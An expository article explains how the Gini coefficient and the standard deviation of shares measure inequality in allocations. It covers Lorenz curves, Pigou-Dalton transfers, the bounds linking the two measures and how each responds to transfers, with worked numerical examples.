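# The Gini coefficient and standard deviation as measures of inequality in allocations

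## What is an unequal allocation, and when is one plainly more equal than another?

The Gini coefficient and the standard deviation measure how unevenly recipients share a quantity. Each turns a list of amounts into one number, which is zero when everyone gets the same amount and grows as the amounts move apart. Economists use the Gini coefficient mainly to measure inequality in incomes and wealth, while the standard deviation is the general-purpose measure of spread in statistics. Anyone with a stock of something to hand out can also use them to see how even the result will be. Some allocations are more equal than others on almost any view, and one can see this without computing either number.

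### Allocations and the rules that produce them

An allocation is a list x1, ..., xn of the amounts that n recipients get. For example, if four people divide 10 units into the allocation (1, 2, 3, 4), the mean, μ, is 2.5. A recipient's share is their amount divided by the total, si = xi / (nμ), so the four shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Shares sum to 1. Doubling every amount changes the allocation but not the shares.

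The units may be money, food parcels, tokens for computer time, or hours of travel to a new clinic. Travel time is a burden, so the person with 4 hours is the worst off of the four. Spread is calculated the same way in either case, so the user has to remember whether high or low amounts are worse. In what follows, more is better unless otherwise noted.

Some allocations arise without anyone choosing them, as a national income distribution largely does. Others come from a mechanism, a rule that turns participants' reports into an allocation and, sometimes, payments. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Splitting the 10 units equally is trivially strategy-proof because it ignores all reports, but if the units are split in proportion to what people say they need, anyone who wants more can exaggerate.

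A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one recipient better off and none worse off. If everyone wants more and the rule already allocates all 10 units, no Pareto improvement exists, because one person can gain only if another loses. Giving an eleventh unit to the person who already has 4 is a Pareto improvement, but it makes the shares less equal.

### Amounts and utilities

An amount is what a recipient gets, and a utility is how much good it does them. The British economist Hugh Dalton stressed this difference at the start of the modern literature, in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920). He compared income to rainfall. A farmer cares about rain because of the crop, and uneven rain is bad because it makes the crop smaller than it could have been. In the same way, uneven income is bad because it makes welfare lower than it could have been.

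To turn this into a measure, Dalton assumed that the welfare of different people adds up, that everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, and that each extra unit of income adds less welfare than the one before. An equal division then gives the highest total welfare. Dalton proposed measuring inequality by dividing that highest total by the actual total. This ratio is 1 when incomes are equal and more than 1 otherwise.

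But the answer depends on how welfare rises with income. Dalton tried two formulas. If welfare is the logarithm of the amount x, (1, 2, 3, 4) has an inequality of about 1.15. If welfare is 1 − 1/x, a case of his other formula, the inequality is about 1.25. Nobody knows the true formula, as Dalton conceded, and there may not be one that fits everyone.

Utilities are also harder to equalize when the goods are indivisible. Endriss (2013), in *Reduction of Economic Inequality in Combinatorial Domains*, studied how to divide such goods among agents who value bundles differently, and gave the example of an allocation with utilities (3, 32, 4). The average is 13, but there may be no allocation that gives everyone 13. The agent with utility 32 may get most of it from one object, and another agent who received that object would not necessarily value it as much. With money or any finely divisible good,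 a designer can at least give everyone the same amount, though this may not equalize their utilities.

The Gini coefficient and the standard deviation can be computed from either kind of list. If travel vouchers have a low Gini coefficient, the vouchers are spread fairly evenly, but the benefit from them may still be very uneven.

### Transfers from richer to poorer

Lacking a welfare formula, Dalton looked for changes that reduce inequality under any reasonable formula. One such change is a transfer from a richer recipient to a poorer one that keeps the total fixed and leaves a smaller gap between them. Economists now call this a Pigou-Dalton transfer, after Dalton and the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, whose *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) Dalton cited for the idea.

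In the running example, moving 1 unit from the person with 4 to the person with 1 gives (2, 2, 3, 3) and reduces the gap between them from 3 to 1. Moving 1.5 units closes the gap completely. Moving 2 units makes the poorer person the richer one and again leaves a gap of 1. The result, (3, 2, 3, 2), contains the same four amounts as (2, 2, 3, 3) in a different order. Moving 3 units swaps the two people's amounts, so the gap stays at 3. Dalton noted that the best transfer is half the difference, and warned that a series of transfers that reverse people's positions might cancel out.

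Definitions of the transfer vary slightly. Mosler's mathematical survey, *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, requires it to leave the order of the recipients unchanged. This requirement makes no difference if it doesn't matter who receives which amount, since a transfer that narrows the gap but reverses two people's order produces the same distribution as a smaller transfer that preserves it. Endriss also requires the gap to narrow but lets the two agents' combined utility rise, because an exact one-for-one exchange of utility may not be possible with indivisible goods.

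Applying the principle requires no welfare formula and no opinion about how much a transfer is worth, but it does require anonymity, meaning that only the amounts count and not who holds them. Someone who thinks the person with 4 units has earned them, or needs them for medical reasons, can agree that (2, 2, 3, 3) is more equal and still think it is worse.

### The Lorenz curve

One can check directly whether transfers lead from one allocation to another, but trying out transfers is tedious. The Lorenz curve makes the check easy. Line up the recipients from poorest to richest and record, for each k, the share of the total that the poorest k of them hold. Kleiber (2005), in *The Lorenz curve in economics and econometrics*, writes this as

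L(k/n) = (sum of the k smallest amounts) / (sum of all amounts), for k = 0, 1, ..., n,

with straight lines between the points. For (1, 2, 3, 4) the poorest quarter holds 0.1 of the total, the poorest half 0.3, the poorest three quarters 0.6, and everyone together 1. On a graph the curve starts at the bottom left corner, rises slowly at first and then more steeply, and reaches the top right corner. Equal division gives the straight diagonal. An unequal allocation gives a curve that sags below it.

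| Allocation of 10 units | Poorest 1 | Poorest 2 | Poorest 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 3, 3) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 2, 5) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |

One allocation Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz curve is never below the other's and is above it at some point. The table shows that (2, 2, 3, 3) dominates (1, 2, 3, 4), and that equal division dominates every other allocation.

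The allocation that came from a transfer dominates the other because a Pigou-Dalton transfer can only raise the curve. Moving a unit from a richer person to a poorer one increases the running total for every group that includes the poorer person but not the richer one, and leaves it unchanged for every other group.

The converse also holds, and it is the central result of the subject. For equal totals and equal numbers of recipients, one allocation Lorenz-dominates another exactly when Pigou-Dalton transfers and relabelling can turn the second into the first. Mosler includes this result in a longer list of equivalent conditions. Mathematicians call the relation majorization and say that the more unequal allocation majorizes the more equal one.

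The converse holds because the transfers can be found one at a time. When both lists are sorted from poorest to richest and compared rank by rank, some ranks have to give and others have to gain. Each transfer goes from the poorest rank that still has to give to the nearest rank below it that still has to gain. Dominance guarantees that such a lower rank exists. The amount transferred is the smaller of what the giver must still lose and what the receiver must still gain, so at least one of them reaches its final amount. With n recipients, this takes at most n − 1 transfers. For example, to get from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5), the person with 3 gives half a unit to the person with 2, and then the person with 4 gives half a unit to the person with 1.

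The result also resolves much of Dalton's difficulty about welfare. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, showed that two distributions with the same mean can be ranked without choosing a particular utility function if their Lorenz curves do not cross. Total welfare is higher under the allocation with the higher Lorenz curve, as long as everyone has the same utility function and each extra unit adds less utility than the last. For example, the utility functions log x and 1 − 1/x give different figures for the inequality of (1, 2, 3, 4), but both give (2, 2, 3, 3) higher total welfare.

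If the totals or the numbers of recipients differ, the comparison needs further assumptions about scale and population size, and Dalton himself rejected the usual assumption about scale. The link with transfers fails when utility cannot pass from one agent to another. Endriss points out that with indivisible goods, a move may raise the curve even though no sequence of feasible transfers and Pareto improvements leads to the new allocation.

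### Where the ideas came from

Max Lorenz published the curve in 1905, with the axes swapped from how they are drawn today. According to Kleiber, the name "Lorenz curve" first appeared in a 1912 textbook by Willford King. In 1912 Corrado Gini proposed the mean difference, an average of the gaps between pairs of amounts, and in 1914 he proposed a "concentration ratio". Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, credits the exact link between Gini's ratio and the area under the Lorenz curve to Gaetano Pietra in 1915. Pigou's book and Dalton's article supplied the principle of transfers, and Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya introduced majorization in 1929. Economists made little use of any of this until Atkinson's 1970 article. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, and Aaberge (2017) recalls that Atkinson learned of them only after the journal had accepted his article.

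### When the curves cross

In the last row of the table, (1.5, 1.5, 2, 5), the poorest person holds 0.15 of the total, up from 0.10 under (1, 2, 3, 4), but the poorest three together hold only 0.50 instead of 0.60. The two curves cross, so neither allocation dominates. No series of Pigou-Dalton transfers can turn either allocation into the other, because such transfers never lower the smallest amount or raise the largest.

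Whether (1, 2, 3, 4) or (1.5, 1.5, 2, 5) is more equal depends on the welfare formula. With logarithms, Dalton's ratio is about 1.15 for the first and 1.18 for the second, so the first is more equal. With 1 − 1/x, the ratios are about 1.25 and 1.22, which reverses the order. The formula 1 − 1/x puts more weight on the poorest person, who has 1 in the first allocation and 1.5 in the second. Two people who both accept the principle of transfers can therefore disagree about this pair without either being mistaken.

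Lorenz curves often cross in real data. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, took Simon Kuznets's figures on individual incomes in twelve countries around 1950 and compared every pair of curves. Great Britain's curve lay above Mexico's, so Britain's incomes were more equal by the Lorenz criterion, but the curves for the United States and India crossed. Of the 66 pairs, 50 (76 per cent) crossed, and the criterion could rank only the other 16. Twelve countries in one period is a small sample, but Schwartz and Winship reported much the same pattern in their other data.

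*Reasons for a translation* (Giorgi, 2005) introduced an English version of Gini's 1914 paper. In that paper, Gini listed two drawbacks of comparing curves by eye: it gives no precise measurement, and it may not show which allocation is more equal when the curves cross. He proposed measuring the area between the curve and the diagonal as a fraction of the largest possible area. A large part of the appeal of a single number like this is that any two allocations can be ranked or are tied.

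The remedy works, but it depends on a choice that Gini's paper does not discuss. Measuring the area combines what one allocation gains at the bottom of the curve with what it loses further up, which fixes how much each counts against the other. The standard deviation weights them differently. Atkinson objected that conventional measures contain welfare judgements of this kind without stating them.

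Every Pigou-Dalton transfer lowers both the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation, as Dalton observed of the standard deviation and of Gini's mean difference. So for a fixed total and a fixed number of recipients, both measures match the Lorenz ranking wherever there is one, and they can rank two allocations differently only if the Lorenz curves cross. In the Kuznets data, the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) put ten of the 66 pairs in opposite orders.

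## How are the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation of shares calculated?

### The Gini coefficient as an average gap

The Gini coefficient, G, is half the average absolute difference between recipients' amounts, divided by the mean:

G = Σi Σj |xi − xj| / (2n²μ).

The double sum runs over all n² ordered pairs, so it counts each pair of people twice and also pairs each person with themselves. In (1, 2, 3, 4), the six pairs of different people have gaps of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 10. Counting each pair twice gives 20, and the average over the 16 ordered pairs is 1.25. Half of that is 0.625, and dividing by the mean of 2.5 gives G = 0.25. Some statisticians leave out the self-pairs and divide by n(n − 1) instead of n², which gives G = 0.333 here. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (Vila and Saulo, 2025) uses this version to estimate inequality from a sample.

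Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient?* explains the Gini coefficient (G) in terms of the expected gap between two people, relative to the mean. If two recipients are drawn at random with replacement, the expected gap between their amounts is 2G times the mean, which in the example is half the mean. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (Mohammed, 2026), a paper on insurance risk, uses an identity that removes the factor of two. The larger of the two amounts exceeds the mean, on average, by half the expected gap, or G times the mean. So with a Gini coefficient of 0.25, the better-off of two randomly drawn recipients has on average 25 per cent more than the mean (3.125 units against 2.5).

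### The ranked sum

A million recipients make a trillion ordered pairs, but sorting the recipients avoids going through them. Number them from the poorest, i = 1, to the richest, i = n. Person i is the richer one in i − 1 pairs and the poorer one in n − i pairs. In the sum of all gaps, xi therefore appears i − 1 times with a plus sign and n − i times with a minus sign, or 2i − n − 1 times on balance. Kopitzke (2026), in *The Gini Index of an Integer Composition*, gives this argument for whole units split into parts, and it works for any amounts. Since the definition counts each pair twice,

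G = Σ (2i − n − 1)·xi / (n²μ) = 2 Σ i·si / n − (n + 1)/n.

For four recipients with amounts 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights 2i − n − 1 are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The weighted sum is −3 − 2 + 3 + 12 = 10, the same sum of gaps as before. The last step replaces the amounts with shares, which sum to 1. Here the shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so Σ i·si = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 3, and G = 2(Σ i·si)/n − (n + 1)/n = 6/4 − 5/4 = 0.25.

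The order of recipients with equal amounts does not affect the result. Sorting from richest to poorest gives −G, so a negative result for non-negative amounts usually means the list was sorted in the wrong direction. *On the estimation of complex statistics combining different surveys* (2024) gives the same ranked formula for a finite population and adapts it to surveys in which respondents represent different numbers of people.

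### The area under the Lorenz curve

G is also twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is 1/2, so G equals 1 minus twice the area under the curve.

For the allocation (1, 2, 3, 4), the Lorenz curve passes through heights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The four strips under it are each 0.25 wide, with average heights of 0.05, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.8. These heights sum to 1.5, so the area under the curve is 0.375. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, which leaves 0.125 between the diagonal and the curve. Doubling this again gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

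To show that this always works, let Lk be the height of the curve after the poorest k people. Twice the area under the curve is the sum of Lk−1 + Lk over all n strips, divided by n. Person i's share is included in every height from Li onwards, so it appears n + 1 − i times among L1, ..., Ln and n − i times among L0, ..., Ln−1, for a total of 2n + 1 − 2i. Because the shares sum to 1, twice the area is (2n + 1)/n − 2 Σ i·si / n. Subtracting this from 1 gives the ranked sum.

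*How Has the Literature on Gini's Index Evolved* (Xu, 2004) collects these formulas and several more, with proofs that they agree. The formulas agree only if the Lorenz curve has a point for every recipient. If all we know is that the poorer half holds 0.3 of the total, the curve has a single corner and gives G = 0.2, because drawing it this way assumes equal shares within each half.

### The standard deviation of shares

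The standard deviation starts from distances to the mean, and the mean share is always 1/n. Square each share's distance from 1/n, average the squares, and take the root:

SD of shares = √( Σ (si − 1/n)² / n ).

In the example, the distances are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Their squares sum to 0.05 and average 0.0125, and the square root of that average is 0.112.

The standard deviation of shares is the standard deviation of amounts divided by the total, nμ. Dividing by μ alone gives the coefficient of variation (CV), so

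SD of shares = CV / n.

The amounts 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 1.118. Dividing this by their mean, 2.5, gives a coefficient of variation of 0.447. Dividing that by the number of amounts, 4, gives 0.112, the standard deviation of the shares.

The Herfindahl index, H, is the sum of squared shares. Economists use it mostly to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is also the chance that two units drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same recipient. Expanding the squares in the variance of shares gives Σ (si − 1/n)² = H − 2/n + 1/n = H − 1/n, so

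H = 1/n + n × (variance of shares).

In the example, H = 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30, which matches 0.25 + 4 × 0.0125. For a fixed number of recipients, minimising any one of H, CV and the standard deviation of shares also minimises the other two.

### Absolute gaps and squared gaps

The standard deviation seems to measure something different from the Gini coefficient, because its formula compares each recipient with the mean instead of with other recipients. But the variance also has a pairwise form:

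variance of amounts = Σi Σj (xi − xj)² / (2n²).

Each squared gap (xi − xj)² expands to xi² + xj² − 2xixj. Summed over all ordered pairs, this gives 2n Σ xi² − 2(Σ xi)², which is 2n² times the variance. In the example, the squared gaps are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 9, which sum to 20, or 40 over ordered pairs. Dividing 40 by 2n² = 32 gives a variance of 1.25, the square of the standard deviation, 1.118. One can therefore define the variance without using the mean, a point that *Gini's mean difference in the theory and application to inflated distributions* traces to a textbook by Yule and Kendall.

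So both measures summarise the same list of gaps. The Gini coefficient averages the gaps themselves, while the CV averages their squares and then takes a root:

G = (average gap) / (2μ), and CV = √(average squared gap) / (√2·μ).

*How to measure multidimensional variation?* (2024) accordingly treats the CV as a "squared" Gini index.

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. In (1, 2, 3, 4), the pair with a gap of 3 contributes 30 per cent of the sum of gaps used to calculate the Gini coefficient and 45 per cent of the sum of squared gaps used to calculate the variance.

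| Gap | Number of pairs | Part of the sum of gaps | Part of the sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 45% |

### The largest possible values

If no amount is negative, both measures are largest when one recipient has everything. No rank is higher than n, so the ranked sum Σ i·si is at most n, and G is at most 2 − (n + 1)/n = (n − 1)/n. A share between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so the Herfindahl index H is at most 1. The variance of shares is then at most (1 − 1/n)/n, and their standard deviation is at most √(n − 1)/n.

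| Measure | Value for (1, 2, 3, 4) | Maximum for n recipients | Maximum for n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | (n − 1)/n | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of shares | 0.112 | √(n − 1)/n | 0.433 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.447 | √(n − 1) | 1.732 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

As the number of recipients grows, the maximum Gini coefficient rises toward 1, while the maximum standard deviation of shares falls toward 0. With 100 recipients, the Gini coefficient can reach 0.99, but the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.0995. A standard deviation of 0.09 would therefore be modest among four recipients but close to the maximum among 100.

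These limits don't hold when amounts can be negative, as with debts. The allocation (−5, 15) has a mean of 5 and a Gini coefficient of 1, which is above the limit of 0.5 for two recipients.

Random division provides a useful baseline. Suppose someone lines up identical units and tosses a coin at each gap between neighbours to decide whether to cut there. Kopitzke proves that the Gini coefficient of the resulting piece sizes tends to 1/3 as the number of units grows.

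### Two recipients, and then three

With two recipients, the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation of shares are equal, so minimising one also minimises the other. If the shares are 1/2 − d and 1/2 + d, with d at least zero, the weights in the ranked sum are −1 and 1, so G = (s2 − s1)/2 = d. Both shares lie at distance d from their mean of 1/2, so their standard deviation is √((d² + d²)/2) = d. For example, a 30:70 split gives 0.2 on both measures.

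With three recipients the measures can disagree. The weights in the ranked sum are −2, 0 and 2, so the Gini coefficient depends only on the gap between the richest and the poorest, relative to the mean. The standard deviation also depends on where the middle person stands. Take two ways to divide 30 units:

| Allocation | Gini coefficient | Standard deviation of shares |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 10, 15) | 0.222 | 0.136 |
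| (7, 7, 16) | 0.200 | 0.141 |

The second allocation has a smaller range, 9 instead of 10, and therefore a lower Gini coefficient. Its standard deviation is higher because one person has far more than the other two. The Lorenz curves cross because the poorest person has more under (7, 7, 16), but the poorest two together have less, 14 units instead of 15.

### How far apart the two measures can be

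The disagreement has limits, and to find them it helps to write the Gini coefficient in terms of a covariance. The covariance of amounts with ranks is the average of i·xi minus the product of the mean rank, (n + 1)/2, and the mean amount, μ. Comparing this with the ranked sum gives a formula that Xu credits to Sudhir Anand:

G = 2 cov(xi, i) / (nμ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The ranks 1 to n have a standard deviation of √((n² − 1)/12), and the amounts have a standard deviation of CV·μ. Substituting these gives

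G ≤ CV·√((n² − 1)/(3n²)).

The two sides are equal only when the amounts rise linearly with rank, meaning they are evenly spaced. The amounts in the running example are evenly spaced, so their Gini coefficient is 0.447 × √(15/48) = 0.25. Two amounts are always evenly spaced, so for n = 2 the formula gives the two-recipient identity, G = CV/2.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) reaches the same bound in a different way. It studies how to target aid at districts whose rates of need differ, and finds that, for a fixed mean and variance, the Gini coefficient of the rates is largest when they are evenly spaced.

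As n grows, the factor in the bound rises towards 1/√3, or about 0.577. The bound with this limiting factor is Glasser's inequality of 1962. *Higher-order Gini indices* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2025) extends it to measures based on more than two draws. Mohammed notes that among continuous distributions only the uniform one, in which every value in a range is equally likely, reaches the limit. For an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones, G is half the CV. Mohammed also shows that no fixed multiple of the average gap is an upper bound on the standard deviation, because in distributions with heavy enough tails the standard deviation grows without limit while the average gap stays bounded.

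For a fixed number of recipients, however, there is a lower bound:

G ≥ CV·√(n − 1)/n.

The bound follows from splitting the sorted list into layers. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) is 1 unit for everyone, plus 1 more for the top three, 1 more for the top two, and 1 more for the richest. If a layer gives an amount h to a fraction p of the recipients, half its average gap is p(1 − p)h and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p))·h, so half the average gap is √(p(1 − p)) times the standard deviation. The layer that goes to everyone adds no spread. For the other layers, this factor is at least √(n − 1)/n, its value when the layer goes to one person or to all but one. The average gaps of the layers add up to the average gap of the whole list, because every layer keeps the recipients in the same order. The standard deviations of the layers add up to at least the standard deviation of the whole list. Half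 the average gap of the whole list is therefore at least √(n − 1)/n times its standard deviation, and dividing by the mean gives the bound.

Of the allocations of 30 units in the last table, (5, 10, 15), which is evenly spaced, has the largest Gini coefficient possible for its CV, and (7, 7, 16), with one person above an otherwise equal group, has the smallest. For three recipients, G is always between 0.471 and 0.544 times the CV, so the two measures are nearly proportional. For a hundred recipients, the factors are 0.0995 and 0.577, so a CV of 0.447 implies only that G is between about 0.04 and 0.26.

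### Quantities that are easy to confuse

The variance of shares in the running example is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.112. Any two allocations rank in the same order by either measure, but two lotteries over allocations may rank differently by average variance than by average standard deviation. Suppose one lottery always produces an allocation with a standard deviation of 0.10, while another produces one with a standard deviation of either 0 or 0.18, with equal chance. The second has the lower average standard deviation, 0.09, but the higher average variance, 0.0162 against 0.01. A designer who wants to minimise expected inequality therefore has to decide which measure to average.

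The standard deviation of amounts has the same units as the thing being divided, while the standard deviation of shares has no units. The two measures rank allocations identically when the total and the number of recipients are fixed, but may rank them differently when the total changes. For example, the amounts in (1, 2, 3, 4) and (11, 12, 13, 14) have the same standard deviation, 1.118, but the standard deviation of shares falls from 0.112 to 0.022.

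Many programs divide by n − 1 instead of n by default when calculating the standard deviation, because statisticians use n − 1 to estimate a population's variance from a sample. R's standard deviation function does this and returns 0.129 for the four shares in the example. An allocation lists every recipient, so there is no larger population to estimate, and n is the right divisor.

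## How does each measure respond when one recipient gains or gives something up?

A small transfer from a richer recipient to a poorer one lowers both measures. How much the Gini coefficient falls depends on how many places apart the two people are in the ranking, while the fall in the standard deviation depends on how much more one has than the other.

### Small transfers

Number the recipients from poorest to richest, and let recipient j give a share e of the total to a poorer recipient i. Assume for now that e is too small to change anyone's rank. The ranked formula for the Gini coefficient is G = 2(Σ k·sk)/n − (n + 1)/n, where the sum weights each share by its rank k. The transfer takes j·e away from the sum and adds i·e, so

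change in G = −(2/n) × (j − i) × e.

The variance of shares changes only through the squares of the two shares involved. The poorer person's square grows by 2e·si + e², and the richer person's changes by −2e·sj + e². Adding these and dividing by n gives

change in variance = (2e/n) × (e − (sj − si)).

The shares (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70) have a Gini coefficient of 0.50 and a variance of 0.0688. We can see how each measure responds by moving 0.01 between different pairs of recipients.

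| Giver and receiver | Rank gap | Share gap | Change in Gini | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-poorest to poorest | 1 | 0.05 | −0.005 | −0.0002 |
| Second-richest to poorest | 2 | 0.10 | −0.010 | −0.00045 |
| Richest to second-richest | 1 | 0.55 | −0.005 | −0.0027 |
| Richest to poorest | 3 | 0.65 | −0.015 | −0.0032 |

Moving 0.01 from the second-poorest recipient to the poorest lowers the Gini coefficient exactly as much as moving 0.01 from the richest to the second-richest. The second transfer lowers the variance more than thirteen times as much as the first. The standard deviation falls from 0.2622 to 0.2618 with the first transfer, or to 0.2570 with the second.

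The variance formula also holds for larger transfers. Variance falls most when e is half the share gap, which is Dalton's best transfer, and is unchanged when e equals the whole gap, because the two people have swapped shares. The Gini formula has to be applied in steps, because each time the receiver overtakes someone, the rank gap shrinks and each further unit lowers G by less. Suppose the richest person in the example gives 0.07 to the poorest. The first 0.05 crosses three ranks and lowers G by 0.075. The receiver then passes the person with 0.10, so the remaining 0.02 crosses only two ranks and lowers G by another 0.02.

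### Where recipients are crowded together

Nine people have the amounts 10, 20, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34, 40 and 50. Moving 1 unit from the person with 20 to the person with 10 lowers the Gini coefficient by 0.0008. Moving 1 unit from the person with 30 to the person with 20 lowers it by 0.0025, three times as much, although the two people are again 10 units apart. The people with 26 and 28 rank between them, so the unit moves down three ranks instead of one. The variance falls by 2 in both cases.

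In a large population, the rank gap between two people is roughly the number of people whose amounts lie between theirs. The Gini coefficient therefore reacts most to a transfer across a given distance in amounts where people are most densely packed. In a typical income distribution this is around the middle, and many economists have concluded that the Gini coefficient is mainly sensitive to the middle class.

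The statistician Joseph Gastwirth disputes this view in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*, tracing it to Atkinson's 1970 article and a 1978 review by Paul Allison. A transfer of a given size between neighbours in the ranking has the same effect wherever they rank, and a small transfer from the richest person to the poorest has twice the effect of one from the richest to the median. Gastwirth tested larger transfers on nine incomes based on American data, using the version of the Gini coefficient that divides by n(n − 1). Moving $10,000 from the richest to the poorest lowered the coefficient by 0.031. No transfer involving two middle incomes changed it by more than 0.010.

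Both sides are right about the arithmetic, but Allison and Atkinson compared transfers between people a given distance apart in income, while Gastwirth mostly compared transfers that span different distances. A transfer from the top to the bottom has a large effect on almost any measure, so it doesn't show whether the Gini coefficient gives the middle too much weight. For someone designing an allocation, the fixed-distance comparison seems more useful. If most recipients get similar amounts and a few get far more, small transfers among the majority can lower the Gini coefficient as much as taking the same quantity from the outliers.

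### Transfers low in the distribution

Neither measure gives a transfer more weight because the two people involved are poorer. With the total and the number of recipients fixed, moving 1 unit from a person with 20 to a person with 10 changes the variance as much as moving it from a person with 120 to a person with 110. Many people would say that the transfer between the poorer pair reduces inequality more. Serge-Christophe Kolm turned this idea into the principle of diminishing transfers, which says that a transfer across a given income gap should count for more the poorer the two people are. Another version uses a gap in ranks instead.

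In *The Effect on Inequality of Changing One or Two Incomes*, Lambert and Lanza (2003) measured how strongly various indices favour the lower end of the distribution, which they called "lower tail concern". The coefficient of variation (CV) scores zero when this is measured by income, and the Gini coefficient scores zero when it is measured by rank. Atkinson's 1970 indices all have positive scores. The Gini coefficient can still react more to a transfer between two poor people than to one between two rich people with the same income gap, but only if more people have incomes between those of the poor pair than between those of the rich pair.

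Creedy (2021), in *Distributional Comparisons Using the Gini Inequality Measure*, gives an example with incomes of 5, 20 and 30. If the richest person gives 5 to the middle one, the incomes become 5, 25 and 25, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.303 to 0.242. Creedy doubts that everyone would call this an improvement, since the poorest person is now further behind the middle one. The Gini coefficient falls by the same amount if the middle person instead gives 5 to the poorest, making the incomes 10, 15 and 30. The variance falls twice as much for the second transfer, but only because the gap between 5 and 20 is wider than the gap between 20 and 30.

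It is easy to build a measure like the Gini coefficient that gives more weight to transfers among poorer recipients. With four recipients, G depends on a weighted sum of their shares, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from poorest to richest. Moving a unit from one recipient to the next poorer one always raises this sum by 1. *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements* (Creedy and Subramanian, 2022) replaces these weights with ones derived from number sequences. The Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3 gives the weights 7, 4, 2 and 1. Moving a unit from the richest recipient to the second-richest then adds 1 to the sum, while moving it from the second-poorest to the poorest adds 3.

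### One recipient gains and nobody loses

Giving one recipient an extra unit of the good also raises the total, so everyone else's share falls as the recipient's rises. This makes the effect on inequality less obvious than for a transfer. The effect depends on whether the recipient is above or below a turning point, which is different for each measure.

For the Gini coefficient, the turning point is a rank. The sum Σ k·sk is an average of the ranks in which each rank counts in proportion to the share its holder has. In other words, it is the average rank of the owner of a randomly chosen unit. A small gain for someone below this average pulls it down, and a gain for someone above it pulls it up. Since G rises and falls with the average, the pivotal rank is

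k* = Σ k·sk = (n(1 + G) + 1)/2.

Lambert and Lanza derive the exact change in G when one recipient gains δ and no ranks change. If the total before the gain was T, the change is (2/n) × δ(k − k*)/(T + δ).

For the CV, the turning point is an amount. The CV rises and falls with the Herfindahl index, Σx²/T². If recipient k gains a small δ, the numerator grows by about 2δ·xk and the denominator by about 2δ·T. The ratio falls if 2xk/(2T) is less than the ratio itself, Σx²/T². The pivotal amount is therefore

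x* = Σx²/Σx = μ(1 + CV²),

which is the average amount held by the owner of a randomly chosen unit. The same turning point applies to the standard deviation of shares, because it is CV/n and n does not change.

If there is any inequality, the pivotal amount is above the mean and the pivotal rank is above the median rank, (n + 1)/2. A gain by someone with more than the mean can still lower the CV, because it also shrinks the shares of people who have even more. By contrast, a small gain lowers the standard deviation of amounts only if the recipient has less than the mean.

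In (1, 2, 3, 4), the pivotal rank and the pivotal amount are both 3, so both measures fall if either of the two poorest people gains a little and rise if the richest does. When one recipient is very rich, the pivotal rank and pivotal amount can correspond to different people. Suppose ten people have 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 28 units. The pivotal rank is 7 and the pivotal amount is 14.2. If the person with 12 units gets one more, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.300 to 0.304, while the CV falls from 0.648 to 0.645. The Gini coefficient rises because this person ranks ninth, above the pivotal rank. The CV falls because 12 is well below the pivotal amount, which the person with 28 units raises.

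The Lorenz curves before and after such a gain always cross. Everyone poorer than the person who gained now has a smaller share of the total, which lowers the start of the curve. Everyone richer also has a smaller share, so the people below them together hold more, which raises the upper end. Lambert and Lanza point out that only a gain at the top, or for a person who alone has the lowest amount, moves the whole curve in one direction.

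In a large population, the pivotal rank is about (1 + G)/2 of the way up the ranking, where G is the Gini coefficient. Gastwirth calculates that a Gini coefficient of 0.30 puts it at the 65th percentile and one of 0.50 at the 75th. Laurence Roope of Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre found that a gain for anyone in the bottom two-thirds of the United Kingdom's income distribution tends to lower its Gini coefficient.

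*Effect of the rise of a person's income on inequality* (Hoffmann, 2001) calls the income at the turning point the relative poverty line and estimates it for Brazil and five of its regions in 1999.

With the CV, some people who have more than the mean would fall below this line and count as relatively poor. VoxEU's *Inequality benchmark incomes* uses the same arithmetic to warn that if growth mainly benefits people above the poverty line but below the turning point, inequality falls but poverty does not.

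The change in the Gini coefficient is proportional to the recipient's distance from the pivotal rank, while the change in the square of the CV is proportional to the distance from the pivotal amount. Among the ten people, the poorest is 6 ranks below the pivotal rank and the richest is 3 above it, so a small gain for the poorest changes the Gini coefficient twice as much as the same gain for the richest. The poorest is 10.2 units from the pivotal amount and the richest is 13.8 units from it, so the richest person's gain changes the CV more.

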